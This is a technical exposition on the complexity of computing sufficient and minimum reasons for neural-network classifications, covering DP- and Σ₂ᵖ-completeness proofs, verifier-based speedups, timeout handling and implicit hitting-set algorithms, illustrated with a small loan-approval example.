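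- {2,3,4} is sufficient. This is a coNP condition, since a single counterexample would refute it.
- {3,4}, {2,4} and {2,3} are not sufficient. This is an NP condition, since the counterexamples 0011, 0101 and 0110 prove it.

The class DP consists of the problems that combine an NP condition with a coNP condition in this way. Judy Goldsmith, Matthias Hagen and Martin Mundhenk proved that it is DP-complete to decide whether a partial assignment is a prime implicant of a given formula. Since MLPs can simulate formulas, deciding whether a partial assignment is a subset-minimal reason is DP-complete for MLPs too.

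A short reduction shows where the hardness comes from. A standard DP-complete problem gives us two formulas F and G with no variables in common and asks whether F is satisfiable and G is not. Take a new variable s and build the formula

H = (s AND NOT G) OR (NOT s AND NOT F).

When s = 1, H reduces to NOT G, so the partial assignment "s = 1" is an implicant of H exactly when G is unsatisfiable. In that case, it is also prime unless we can drop s, which would require H to be true everywhere. Since H reduces to NOT F when s = 0, this happens exactly when F is also unsatisfiable. Therefore "s = 1" is a prime implicant of H exactly when F is satisfiable and G is unsatisfiable.

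For example, let F be the variable y and G be z AND NOT z. Then H simplifies to s OR NOT y, and "s = 1" is a prime implicant. If we change F to y AND NOT y, H is always true and s becomes unnecessary. If we instead change G to z, s = 1 no longer guarantees that H is true, because z = 1 makes H false.

To turn this into a question about a network, we convert H into an MLP and set s = 1 and every other input feature to 0. If the network outputs 0 on this input, G is satisfiable and the answer is no. Otherwise, we ask whether {s} is a subset-minimal reason. Even a single-feature reason can therefore be hard to confirm.

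DP contains both NP and coNP but is only slightly harder than either, since two calls to an NP oracle are enough, one for each condition. With an exact solver, the deletion algorithm finds a counterexample for each feature it keeps, and all of these remain valid for the final set. Running the network once on each counterexample therefore confirms that no feature is superfluous, and a solver is needed only to confirm sufficiency.

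### Making the checks fewer and cheaper

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the deletion algorithm makes 784 checks, each of which can take exponential time. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 reduce the number of checks or the work in each one.

Freeing many features at once can reduce the number of checks. If the remaining set is sufficient, a single check has dealt with the whole batch. If it isn't, we split the batch in half and try again. Locating a feature that has to stay takes about log₂ n checks, or ten for 784 pixels, so roughly 100 checks are enough if only ten pixels have to stay. If several hundred have to stay, most batches fail and the algorithm ends up trying single pixels after wasting time on the batches.

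De Palma and colleagues found that halving can either shorten or lengthen the computation. On an MNIST network with 20 ReLU units, where reasons averaged 71 pixels, halving reduced the time per image from 183 seconds to 65. On a convolutional MNIST network with seven layers and reasons of about 457 pixels, it increased the time from 7,980 seconds to 9,165. Their system, FaVeX, starts by halving. The first time it fails to free a single feature, it switches permanently to trying features one at a time. This fits its order, which puts the features most likely to be removable first.

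FaVeX also reuses work from earlier checks, because consecutive checks often differ by only one free feature. Its verifier splits the problem into cases according to which ReLU units are active. FaVeX stores the cases it has at the end of one check and starts the next check from them. It also keeps the point that came closest to changing the decision in the last search for a counterexample, and looks for a new counterexample by varying only the newly freed feature around that point. The contribution of each addition was measured on the traffic-sign network with 100 ReLU units, averaged over 100 images.

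| Method | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 688 |
| Halving | 477 |
| Halving, with stored cases | 275 |
| The same, with the restricted counterexample search | 55 |
| FaVeX (the same, with the switch to single features) | 30 |

The reasons had about 287 pixels regardless of method, so the gain is entirely in time. On the seven-layer network, storing cases reduced the time only from 9,165 to 9,116 seconds. De Palma and colleagues suggest that with so many more units, a split that helps in one check is unlikely to help in the next.

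In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store combinations of active and inactive units that the verifier has already ruled out. Such a combination, called a conflict, remains impossible in any later check that fixes at least the same features. For example, when features 2 and 3 of the loan network are fixed at 1, the weighted sum in the hidden unit is x₄. This sum cannot be negative, so the unit cannot be inactive, and this remains true if we fix feature 4 too. But if we free feature 3, the sum becomes x₃ + x₄ − 1, which can be negative, so the conflict no longer holds.

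A halving search can therefore reuse conflicts when a batch fails and it tries part of that batch, but not when a batch succeeds and it goes on to free more features.

This limits how much they can help. Elsaleh and colleagues tested 1,000 traffic-sign images on a convolutional network, and only 70 produced conflicts that later checks could use. On these 70, reusing conflicts reduced the average size of the reason found within the time budget from 848.5 features to 844.2, or by about 0.5%. Reuse began to help after about 20 seconds, and before that the time spent recording conflicts sometimes made the search slightly slower. The paper's reported speedup of up to 1.9 times comes from a different task, verifying a spacecraft-docking controller. The traffic-sign reasons are also much longer than those from FaVeX, but the networks differ, and in the traffic-sign test a free feature could take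 any value in its domain.

Some checks need no solver. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, first compute a range for every unit from the ranges of its inputs, and call a mixed-integer solver only if the output ranges do not determine the decision. For the order 4, 3, 2, 1 on the loan network, the ranges settle three of the four checks. In those three, x₁ is fixed at 1 and h is never negative, so x₁ + h − 1 is at least 0. Freeing feature 1 gives an inconclusive range, from −1 to 1, so that check requires the solver.

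Even when we need the solver, the ranges simplify the problem. Suppose we have freed feature 1 and are now trying to free feature 2, with features 3 and 4 fixed at 1. The sum in the hidden unit is x₂, which cannot be negative, so we can replace the ReLU with the equation h = x₂. The encoding no longer needs a binary variable for whether the unit is active, and the problem becomes an ordinary linear program.

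Gomes and colleagues compared their method with the original method by Ignatiev and colleagues on small networks. Both methods return the same reasons. Dividing their total times by the number of inputs gives these averages.

| Dataset | Features | Network | Original method (s) | With ranges (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60 | 3 layers of 4 units | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Sonar | 60 | 8 layers of 12 units | 7.7 | 2.8 |
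| Digits | 64 | 3 layers of 8 units | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Digits | 64 | 6 layers of 12 units | 19.5 | 2.1 |
| MNIST | 784 | 4 layers of 8 units | 73 | 122 |
| MNIST | 784 | 6 layers of 8 units | 459 | 126 |

The method takes longer on the easiest networks but saves time on networks that are harder for the solver. On the last network in the table, the total solver time for 20 images fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13, while the overall time fell from 9,171 seconds to 2,513. Almost all the remaining time must go into work outside the solver, such as computing ranges and rewriting constraints. This overhead now accounts for nearly all the running time on the larger networks, although Gomes and colleagues describe it as minimal.

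Another approach is to run the checks on a smaller network. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues merge neurons that behave alike on the inputs in question, such as sigmoid neurons that all output nearly 1, and bound the resulting error. The smaller network returns a range for each class score that always contains the original network's score. If the lowest possible score of the winning class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class, the fixed features are sufficient for the original network too.

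The converse does not hold. For example, suppose we crudely replace the hidden unit of the loan network with the bound 0 ≤ h ≤ 1. With feature 1 fixed, x₁ + h − 1 is at least 0, which confirms that {1} is sufficient. With features 2, 3 and 4 fixed and feature 1 free, x₁ + h − 1 ranges from −1 to 1, so this check is inconclusive. In the original network, h would be exactly 1, so {2,3,4} would pass an exact check.

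A reason that is minimal for the smaller network may therefore contain features that the original network does not need. To remove them, Bassan and colleagues restore some of the merged neurons and continue deleting features from that reason. No round adds features, and the process ends with a reason that is provably subset-minimal for the original network. A user can stop earlier and still have a sufficient reason.

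In experiments, this produced smaller reasons in less time than earlier verifier-based methods. In the same experiments, heuristic methods that sample inputs instead of verifying the whole region usually produced sets that were not sufficient.

### What a timeout costs

Verifiers for large networks usually run with a time limit, so a check can end without an answer. The safe response is to keep the feature. Elsaleh and colleagues, for instance, treat a timeout like a counterexample. The final set is still sufficient, because every removal rests on a proof. However, it may not be minimal, because the proof of minimality requires every failed check to show that the smaller set was insufficient, and a timeout doesn't show this.

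In the loan example with the order 4, 3, 2, 1, suppose the check for feature 3 times out. The algorithm keeps feature 3, removes feature 2, and then finds that feature 1 has to stay. It returns {1,3}, which is sufficient but not subset-minimal. To make it subset-minimal, we only need to recheck the features that timed out, with more time or a better verifier, because the other kept features have counterexamples and remain necessary as S shrinks.

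On large networks, every feature in the reason can be there only because its check timed out. De Palma and colleagues tested the seven-layer network, which has about 230,000 ReLU units, with a limit of 60 seconds per check. For three MNIST images, the ordinary procedure took four hours per image and returned reasons averaging 452 pixels. It found no counterexamples, so it provided no evidence that any of these pixels was necessary.

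Their response was to change what the algorithm aims for. They treat the verifier as a function with three possible results: a proof that the decision is stable, a counterexample, or no conclusion. A verifier-optimal reason divides the features into a set R of free features, a set C of features with counterexamples, and a set U of unknowns. The reason itself is C together with U. The definition has three conditions:

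1. The verifier proves that the decision is stable when the features in R are free, but not when any one further feature is free as well.
2. When R and U are both free, the verifier reaches no conclusion.
3. When R, U and any one feature from C are free, the verifier finds a counterexample.

A complete verifier always reaches a conclusion, so U is empty and the definition reduces to ordinary subset-minimality. With an incomplete verifier, the main change is that a feature whose check timed out stays in the reason but is free in all later checks. The verifier then searches a larger region, where counterexamples are easier to find.

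If the decision is stable when the features in R and U are free, then C alone is sufficient. It is also subset-minimal, because every feature in it has a counterexample. If the decision is not stable, the reason needs at least some of the features in U, and some of the features in C may then be unnecessary.

De Palma and colleagues illustrate this with a nine-feature network. In the ordinary run, the verifier frees features 1 to 5, finds a counterexample for 6, times out on 7, frees 8 and times out on 9, so the reason is {6,7,9}. In the verifier-optimal run, feature 7 remains free after its timeout, and the verifier finds counterexamples for 8 and 9. The reason is then {6,7,8,9}, with 7 as the only unknown.

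This result does not satisfy the first condition of De Palma and colleagues' definition. The ordinary run had already shown that the verifier can prove the decision stable when features 1 to 5 and 8 are free, so R could have included feature 8. They state as a theorem that their algorithm's output always meets the definition, but in this mode the algorithm never tests a feature with the unknowns held fixed. The set it returns is sufficient, but it may contain features that the same verifier could have freed.

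In practice the reasons grew very little. The table gives averages over ten images for a three-layer convolutional network with about 25,000 ReLU units, and over three images for the seven-layer network. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs.

| Network and images | Procedure | Pixels with a counterexample | Pixels without one | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, MNIST | ordinary | 0 | 248 | 45 min |
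| | verifier-optimal | 160 | 94 | 10 min |
| 3 layers, CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 0 | 461 | 2.5 h |
| | verifier-optimal | 210 | 252 | 19 min |
| 7 layers, MNIST | ordinary | 0 | 452 | 4.0 h |
| | verifier-optimal | 207 | 249 | 1.2 h |
| 7 layers, CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 0 | 731 | 7.1 h |
| | verifier-optimal | 467 | 266 | 1.8 h |

The verifier-optimal procedure is faster because a check ends as soon as the verifier finds a counterexample. But the reasons are still long, covering more than half of an MNIST image on the seven-layer network, even though each free pixel could change by at most a quarter of the brightness scale.

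## Why the minimum version is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy

The deletion algorithm needs only one sufficiency check per feature, but the reason it returns may be much longer than the shortest one. To find a minimum reason, we have to choose among all the sets of a given size. Barceló and colleagues proved that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for MLPs by showing that it belongs to Σ₂ᵖ and reducing a known Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem about formulas to it.

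### Choosing a set, then checking every completion

For an MLP f, an input x and a number k, the question is whether

there is a set S of at most k features such that, for all completions z of S, f(z) = f(x).

This is the form that defines Σ₂ᵖ. S and z each take n bits to write down, and checking the last condition takes one run of the network.

The loan rule x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄) refuses the applicant 0000, and no single feature is a sufficient reason for this refusal. The set {1} fails because the rule accepts 0111, and {2}, {3} and {4} fail because it accepts 1000. Checking four candidates is quick, but with 784 pixels and k = 10 there are about 2 × 10²² candidates, and each one needs its own sufficiency check.

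For an MLP, checking whether a set S of k features is a sufficient reason is a coNP problem, so S does not count as a short proof of a yes-answer. To prove a no-answer, we must refute every set of k features. For a decision tree, we can check S in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. Membership in Σ₂ᵖ is therefore only an upper bound, and we need a reduction to show that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for MLPs.

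### Shortening an implicant

The reduction starts from a known problem, Shortest Implicant Core, which concerns formulas that are an OR of ANDs. Each AND is a term, and the variables and negated variables in it are its literals. Given such a formula φ, one of its terms t and a number k, the problem asks whether φ has an implicant made up of at most k of the literals in t.

For φ = (a AND b) OR (a AND NOT b), t = a AND b and k = 1, the answer is yes, because a = 1 makes φ true whatever b is. The literal b alone is not enough, since φ is false when a = 0.

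Christopher Umans introduced the problem in 1998 while studying how hard it is to find the shortest formula equivalent to a given one. The full version of his proof that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete appeared in 2001 in *The minimum equivalent DNF problem and shortest implicants*. *Completeness in the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy*, a catalogue of such problems by Schaefer and Umans (2002), defines it slightly differently, with any implicant of φ in place of the term t. The two versions are equivalent because adding an implicant to φ as a term does not change the value of φ. The catalogue also records that even approximating the smallest size is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

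Shortest Implicant Core resembles the search for a minimum reason in that both restrict which literals we may use. A sufficient reason has to agree with the input, and the implicant can use only literals from the given term. But an input gives a value to every variable, while a term can leave some out, a difference Barceló and colleagues had to work around.

In abduction, an explanation is a set of hypotheses that is consistent with the background knowledge and, together with it, entails the observation. Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob showed in 1995 that deciding whether an explanation exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the background knowledge can be any set of formulas, a result cited in *Complexity of Propositional Abduction for Restricted Sets of Boolean Functions*. Asking for an explanation with at most k hypotheses is at least as hard, because k can be the number of all available hypotheses.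 This does not settle the question for classifiers, because the full input always explains a classifier's decision. Any extra hardness there has to come from the limit on the explanation's size.

### Why Shortest Implicant Core is hard

The standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is to decide, given a formula ψ with two groups of variables, x and y, whether some values for x make ψ true for all values of y. Larry Stockmeyer and Celia Wrathall proved it complete in the 1970s. It remains complete when ψ is restricted to an OR of ANDs with at most three literals each.

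For example, let ψ = (x AND y) OR (NOT x AND NOT y), which is true when x equals y. The answer is no, because no value of x equals both values of y. If we remove the NOT in front of x, ψ becomes (x AND y) OR (x AND NOT y), and the answer is yes, with x = 1.

To reduce this problem to Shortest Implicant Core, we let the choice of literals represent the choice of x. *Fixed-Parameter Tractable Reductions to SAT* (De Haan and Szeider, 2014) sketches a proof based on the same idea. Here is a version for a formula ψ with variables x₁, …, xₘ.

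1. Replace each xᵢ with two new variables, pᵢ for "xᵢ is true" and qᵢ for "xᵢ is false". In ψ, write pᵢ for xᵢ and qᵢ for NOT xᵢ.
2. Add a selector variable zᵢ for each i.
3. Let φ be the OR of the following terms:
   - zᵢ AND pᵢ, and zᵢ AND qᵢ, for each i;
   - every term of the rewritten ψ, with "NOT z₁ AND … AND NOT zₘ" attached;
   - the term t, which is the AND of all the pᵢ and all the qᵢ.
4. Ask whether φ has an implicant made up of at most m of the 2m literals in t.

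Let C be a set of at most m literals from t. Since no pᵢ or qᵢ appears negated in φ, changing one of them from 0 to 1 cannot make φ false. To test whether C is an implicant, we can therefore set all the literals of t outside C to 0, which makes t false.

If zᵢ is the only selector equal to 1, φ reduces to pᵢ OR qᵢ. So C can be an implicant only if it contains pᵢ or qᵢ for every i. It has at most m literals, so it must contain exactly one from each pair, and so chooses a value for every xᵢ. If all the selectors are 0, φ reduces to ψ with these values of x, and this has to be true for all y. These values therefore answer the original question.

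Conversely, suppose some values of x make ψ true for all y. Then the m literals corresponding to those values, one from each pair, form an implicant of φ. If any selector is 1, the literal from its pair makes φ true, and if all selectors are 0, ψ makes φ true.

The selectors rule out any set that contains both p₁ and q₁ but neither p₂ nor q₂. Such a set would assign x₁ both true and false and give x₂ no value.

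When ψ says that x equals y, there is only one pair and one selector, and the construction gives

φ = (z AND p) OR (z AND q) OR (NOT z AND p AND y) OR (NOT z AND q AND NOT y) OR (p AND q).

Neither p nor q alone is an implicant, because φ is false when q, z and y are all 0, and also when p and z are 0 and y is 1. Both literals are needed, so the answer for k = 1 is correctly no. For the other ψ, the fourth term becomes NOT z AND p AND NOT y, so p alone is an implicant.

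Umans's own reduction also starts from the problem about x and y, as Dick and Umans (2009) explain in *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σp2 minimization problems*. It is more complicated because it encodes the values of x in a larger set of variables to also show that approximating the size is hard.

### Why the formula cannot be used directly

The reduction needs more than an MLP with the same outputs as φ, which we already know how to build. An input that makes t true must also give values to the variables that t leaves out, and a sufficient reason with at most k features can use these values.

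Suppose a lender requires documents 1 and 2 from businesses and documents 3 and 4 from private individuals. Let xᵢ = 1 if document i is in order, and let y = 1 if the applicant is a business. The lender approves the application if the following formula is true:

φ = (x₁ AND x₂ AND y) OR (x₃ AND x₄ AND NOT y) OR (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄).

The last term never changes a decision, since an applicant with all four documents meets whichever requirement applies. We take this term as t and set k = 3.

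No three of the four documents guarantee approval. If document 1 or 2 is missing from the set, the applicant might be a business without that document. If document 3 or 4 is missing, the applicant might be an individual without it. The only implicant inside t therefore has all four literals, and the answer to Shortest Implicant Core is no.

Suppose we convert φ into an MLP. The input has x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = x₄ = 1, but it must also assign a value to y. If y = 1, then x₁, x₂ and y form a sufficient reason with three features. If y = 0, then x₃, x₄ and y do. The answer about the MLP is yes in both cases, so this is not a valid reduction.

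### Making the outside variables too expensive

Barceló and colleagues solve this by splitting every variable outside t into k + 1 copies. In the lending example, we replace y with y₁, y₂, y₃ and y₄. For each copy we write out the whole formula:

φᵢ = (x₁ AND x₂ AND yᵢ) OR (x₃ AND x₄ AND NOT yᵢ) OR (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄).

The new classifier computes φ′ = φ₁ AND φ₂ AND φ₃ AND φ₄. This is like requiring one set of documents to get four loan applications approved, each from either a business or an individual. The input sets every xᵢ to 1 and every yᵢ to 0.

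| Features fixed at their input values | Number of features | With one copy of y | With four copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃, x₄ and one copy of y | 3 | sufficient | fails, for example when y₂ = 1 and x₁ = 0 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 4 | sufficient | sufficient |
| x₃, x₄ and all four copies of y | 6 | not applicable | sufficient |

Fixing y₁ helps only with the first application. A reason that leaves out documents 1 and 2 has to fix all four copies, which makes it longer than the reason that includes all the documents. The minimum size is now 4, so the answer for k = 3 is no, as required.

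The general reduction works in the same way. Given φ, t and k, it makes k + 1 copies of every variable that does not appear in t. Let φᵢ be φ with each of these variables replaced by its i-th copy, and let φ′ be the AND of all the φᵢ. The input gives the variables in t the values that make t true and sets all the copies to 0. The classifier returns 1 on this input because t is true in every φᵢ.

We have to show that φ has an implicant made of at most k literals from t if and only if this input has a sufficient reason with at most k features.

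Suppose first that C is such an implicant. Each φᵢ is φ with some variables renamed, but the variables from t keep their names. C mentions only variables from t, so it makes every φᵢ true, and therefore makes φ′ true. The literals in C also agree with the input, so they form a sufficient reason.

Suppose that S is a sufficient reason with at most k features. The k + 1 groups of copies are disjoint, so by the pigeonhole principle at least one group, say group j, has no features in S. Because S guarantees that φ′ is true, it also guarantees that φⱼ is true. Features in S from other groups do not appear in φⱼ, so we can drop them without losing this guarantee. The remaining features all come from t. When we rename the variables in φⱼ back to the originals, these features form an implicant of φ inside t with at most k literals.

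This reduction takes polynomial time. If k is at least the number of literals in t, then t is a suitable implicant and no further computation is needed. Otherwise, k + 1 is at most the number of literals in t, so the formula grows by at most that factor.

With only k copies, the reduction could fail. For example, let φ = (NOT y) OR t, where t = x₁ AND … AND xₖ₊₁. No k literals of t imply φ. But if y has k copies, all 0 in the input, fixing just those copies makes every φᵢ true, which gives a sufficient reason of size k.

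### From the formula to a network

The copying turns φ into an AND of ORs of ANDs, which is no longer an instance of Shortest Implicant Core. This does not matter, because an MLP can simulate any formula. For the lending example, the following units are enough:

aᵢ = relu(x₁ + x₂ + yᵢ − 2)
bᵢ = relu(x₃ + x₄ − yᵢ − 1)
c = relu(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3)
dᵢ = relu(1 − aᵢ − bᵢ − c)
output = step(−d₁ − d₂ − d₃ − d₄)

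The units in the first hidden layer compute the terms. In the second hidden layer, dᵢ is 1 if every term of φᵢ is false, and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 only when all four dᵢ are 0, which means every φᵢ is true.

On the chosen input, every bᵢ and c equal 1, so every dᵢ is 0 and the network approves. If we then set x₁ = 0 and y₂ = 1, the units a₂, b₂ and c are 0. This makes d₂ equal to 1, and the network refuses. The network has 13 hidden units.

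Barceló and colleagues observed that some hardness results also hold for shallow networks. This is one of them, because any formula that the reduction produces fits into two hidden layers in the same way.

With a different way of copying, a single hidden layer is enough. In a thesis on shortening formulas, Buchfuhrer (2008), *The complexity of formula minimization*, a variable becomes more expensive to use when an AND of several new variables replaces it. In the lending example, we can replace y with y₁ AND y₂ AND y₃ AND y₄, and set all four copies to 1 in the input. NOT y then means that at least one copy is 0, so the term x₃ AND x₄ AND NOT y becomes four terms:

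(x₁ AND x₂ AND y₁ AND y₂ AND y₃ AND y₄)
OR (x₃ AND x₄ AND NOT y₁) OR … OR (x₃ AND x₄ AND NOT y₄)
OR (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄).

A set of three features leaves at least one copy free. Since the fixed copies are all 1, the AND of all the copies still depends on the free ones. Fixing only some of the copies therefore doesn't help, and the minimum size is again 4. This formula is an OR of six ANDs, so an MLP needs only six units in one hidden layer.

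In this version, a term with r negated variables of this kind turns into (k + 1)ʳ terms, so r has to be small. Each term of the formula φ built from ψ contains at most three of the y variables, but some terms contain all m selectors negated. We therefore set the copies of the selectors to 0 in the input and treat NOT zᵢ as the AND of the negated copies. Then we only have to expand selectors without a NOT, and each term has at most one. The formula stays polynomial in size, so finding a minimum reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even for MLPs with one hidden layer.

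### Would a simpler source problem do?

The NeurIPS reviewer who asked why a reason needs to be minimum also suggested a shorter proof. Finding a shortest implicant of a formula, without a term t to restrict the choice, is already Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The reviewer wrote that the proof therefore didn't need to start from Shortest Implicant Core, except to prove something about MLPs of depth 2.

The premise is correct. Schaefer and Umans list the unrestricted problem as Σ₂ᵖ-complete for both circuits and formulas. But the suggested proof does not work as it stands, because the shortest implicant may disagree with the input. For example, the shortest implicant of

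F = (NOT x₁) OR (x₂ AND x₃)

is x₁ = 0, with one literal. At the input 000, the feature x₁ is a sufficient reason by itself. At 111, however, x₁ has the wrong value, and the minimum reason consists of x₂ and x₃. A reduction has to produce one particular input, and it cannot know in advance which inputs agree with a shortest implicant. Trying all of them would take 2ⁿ questions. The reviewer's argument does work for a different problem, in which we ask whether any input with output 1 has a sufficient reason of size at most k.

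We can repair the proof by giving each variable a pair of features, as with pᵢ and qᵢ above, so that a single input makes both of the variable's literals available. But then the formula has to rule out reasons that use both features of a pair, and we still need copies to represent the variables that the implicant leaves free. Starting from Shortest Implicant Core is less work because the term already determines which input to use.

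The exception for MLPs of depth 2, which have one hidden layer, is well founded. Such a network can easily compute an OR of ANDs, for which the unrestricted problem appears to be easier than Shortest Implicant Core. Schaefer and Umans place the unrestricted problem in a class between coNP and Σ₂ᵖ, where an algorithm may guess only about log² n bits before the coNP check.

We can show by counting why so few bits are enough. Suppose φ has M terms and C is a shortest implicant. Once we fix the literals in C, the terms that can still be true must together cover every assignment to the remaining variables. A term with r literals left covers a fraction 1/2ʳ of these assignments, so at least one term has r ≤ log₂ M. C therefore contains all but at most log₂ M of that term's literals. Every term is itself an implicant, so C is no longer than this term and has at most log₂ M literals from elsewhere.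 With 1,024 terms, we can describe C by naming one term, up to ten literals to remove from it and up to ten to add. Each literal takes about log n bits to name.

This argument fails when C must be contained in a given term, because C may then be much longer than the other terms. The formula built from ψ has z₁ AND p₁ as a term, so it always has an implicant with two literals, but an implicant contained in t needs at least m literals.

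### What completeness rules out

No algorithm can always find a minimum reason with a polynomial number of calls to an exact verifier and a polynomial amount of other work, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

Suppose such an algorithm existed. Every problem in Σ₂ᵖ reduces to finding a minimum reason, so the algorithm would solve them all with polynomially many oracle calls. By swapping its yes and no answers, we could also solve every problem of the reverse form, "for all choices there is a response". The two kinds of problem would then be equally hard, so adding further alternations of "there is" and "for all" would never produce a harder problem, and every higher level of the hierarchy would equal the second. Most researchers think this is unlikely. Buchfuhrer draws the same conclusion about shortening formulas, where practical methods also rely on calls to solvers for coNP-hard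 problems.

A faster verifier therefore cannot solve the problem on its own, since the limit applies even if every sufficiency check takes a single step. An efficient rule for choosing the order in the deletion algorithm cannot always succeed either. Some order always leads to a minimum reason in n checks, so a rule that always found such an order with polynomially many verifier calls would give us the algorithm we have just ruled out.

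Even if we look only for very short reasons, checking every set of k pixels quickly becomes impractical as k increases. The number of sets grows roughly as nᵏ, where n is the number of pixels. This is polynomial for any fixed k, but with 784 pixels and k = 3 there are already about 80 million sets to check.

De Haan and Szeider examined whether Shortest Implicant Core can be translated into a single SAT instance whose size may grow very fast with k, but only as a fixed power of the size of the formula. They showed that the problem is complete for the class ∃ᵏ∀*. No complete problem for this class is known to have such a translation, and if one did, all would. Barceló and colleagues' reduction leaves k unchanged, so such a translation for minimum reasons in MLPs would also give one for Shortest Implicant Core.

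The problem is easier at the other extreme, where we only want to know whether three pixels can be freed. We can try the same 80 million sets of three and run the network on the eight completions of each. This takes about 640 million runs and doesn't require a solver.

### Hard networks and trained networks

Σ₂ᵖ-completeness concerns only the worst cases. The networks in the proof are translations of logical formulas, with groups of features that exist only to make certain reasons too long. The proof gives no reason to think that training on data produces networks like these. Minimum reasons are also easy to find for many networks. For example, if a network has 784 features but its output depends on only one, that feature alone is the minimum reason for every decision.

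Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that the focus on worst cases is a limitation. They suggest looking for parameters that describe more precisely how difficult a class of models is to interpret in practice. Their proof doesn't show which properties of a trained network would make its minimum reasons easy to find.

Experience with another Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, minimizing an OR of ANDs, is mildly encouraging. Buchfuhrer reports that logic circuit designers routinely use heuristics to minimize fairly large circuits. But a heuristic doesn't generally prove that its answer is the smallest possible, and that proof is the hard part of finding a minimum reason.

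## Computing a minimum reason exactly

Σ₂ᵖ-completeness rules out a method that is fast on every network, but an exact method may still finish on many. Ignatiev and colleagues proposed one in 2018, alongside the deletion algorithm. The exact method starts with the empty set instead of the full set, tries candidates in order of size, and uses each failed check to rule out other candidates.

### Learning from failed checks

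For the applicant 1111, the set {2,3} is not a sufficient reason because the loan rule x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄) refuses 0110. This counterexample differs from 1111 only on features 1 and 4. It is a completion of every set that contains neither feature, so the empty set, {2} and {3} also fail. Every sufficient reason for 1111 must therefore contain feature 1 or feature 4.

We can call {1,4} the difference set of this counterexample. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them, so a sufficient reason has to be a hitting set for all the difference sets we have found. The algorithm works as follows:

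1. Start with an empty collection of difference sets.
2. Find a smallest set h that hits every set in the collection.
3. Check whether h is a sufficient reason. If it is, return h.
4. If it isn't, add the difference set of the counterexample to the collection and go back to step 2.

Here is an unlucky run for 1111, in which step 2 never picks feature 1 if another choice is equally small.

| Round | Candidate | Counterexample | Difference set |
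|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty set | 0000 | {1,2,3,4} |
| 2 | {2} | 0100 | {1,3,4} |
| 3 | {3} | 0010 | {1,2,4} |
| 4 | {4} | 0001 | {1,2,3} |
| 5 | {1} | none | |

After round 4, only feature 1 is in all four difference sets, so {1} is the only candidate of size 1. It passes the check, so it is the minimum reason.

Smaller difference sets would have saved two rounds. In the first counterexample, 0000, we can change features back to 1 one at a time and keep each change if the rule still refuses. This works for features 2 and 3 but not for 4 or 1, so we get 0110, with the difference set {1,4}. The next candidate might be {4}, which fails on 0101 and gives {1,3}. Only feature 1 is in both sets, so the third candidate is {1}, which passes the check. Shrinking the first counterexample took four runs of the classifier and no solver.

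The method comes from *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets* (2016), by Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva, which uses it to find the minimum-weight explanation in logical abduction. There, the method chooses from a finite list of hypotheses, but a real-valued feature can take infinitely many values. The 2018 paper therefore considers only the values in the input being explained.

### Why the first candidate to pass is minimum

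Ignatiev and colleagues do not prove that their version is correct, saying that this follows from the earlier work. The proof is short.

Every sufficient reason for the input x must hit every difference set in the collection, meaning that it contains at least one feature from each. Suppose a sufficient reason S contained no feature from some difference set D. The counterexample that produced D differs from x only on D, so it would agree with x on S but have a different output. This contradicts the assumption that S is sufficient.

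The candidate h is a smallest set that does this, so no sufficient reason has fewer features than h. If h is sufficient, it is a minimum reason.

The algorithm also always terminates. When h fails, the counterexample agrees with x on every feature in h, so the new difference set contains no feature from h. This means h is no longer a hitting set, and the algorithm cannot choose it again. The number of feature sets is finite, and the full set always remains a candidate. This also holds for real-valued features, because the algorithm records only which features changed.

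The candidates never get smaller, since adding a set to the collection cannot reduce the size of a minimum hitting set. So if we interrupt the algorithm, the size of the current candidate is a lower bound on the size of the minimum reason. For the refusal at 0000, the empty set fails on 1000, which gives the difference set {1}. The candidate {1} then fails on 0111, which gives {2,3,4}. These two sets have no feature in common, so even before we check {1,2} and find that it is sufficient, we know that every reason needs at least two features.

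An interrupted run, however, doesn't give us a sufficient reason. If we interrupt the deletion algorithm instead, we have a sufficient reason but don't know how much larger it is than the minimum.

### Two hard problems in a loop

Each round involves two hard problems. The sufficiency check in step 3 is coNP-complete. Step 2 is NP-hard even if every difference set has only two features. In that case, we can draw each feature as a point and each difference set as a line between two points. Finding the fewest points that touch every line is the minimum vertex cover problem, which is known to be NP-hard. Ignatiev and colleagues used a MILP solver or an SMT solver (which combines logic with arithmetic) for the checks. For the hitting sets, they used RC2, a solver for MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible.

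Steps 2 and 3 correspond to the two parts of the question "is there a set S such that, for all completions z of S, f(z) = f(x)?" Step 2 searches for S, and step 3 searches for a completion z of S with f(z) ≠ f(x).

We could remove the "for all" by listing the difference set of every input with the wrong output. A set that hits every difference set is sufficient, because no input with the wrong output agrees with x on that set. Finding a minimum reason would then be a single hitting set problem, but the list could have almost 2ⁿ entries. The algorithm adds entries only as needed, which is why the hitting sets are called implicit.

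Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, the algorithm must sometimes need more than polynomially many rounds, and therefore a very large number of entries. Each step can be solved with polynomially many calls to an NP oracle. If the number of rounds were also always polynomial, the whole algorithm would run in polynomial time with an NP oracle. Because the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, such an algorithm would collapse the hierarchy.

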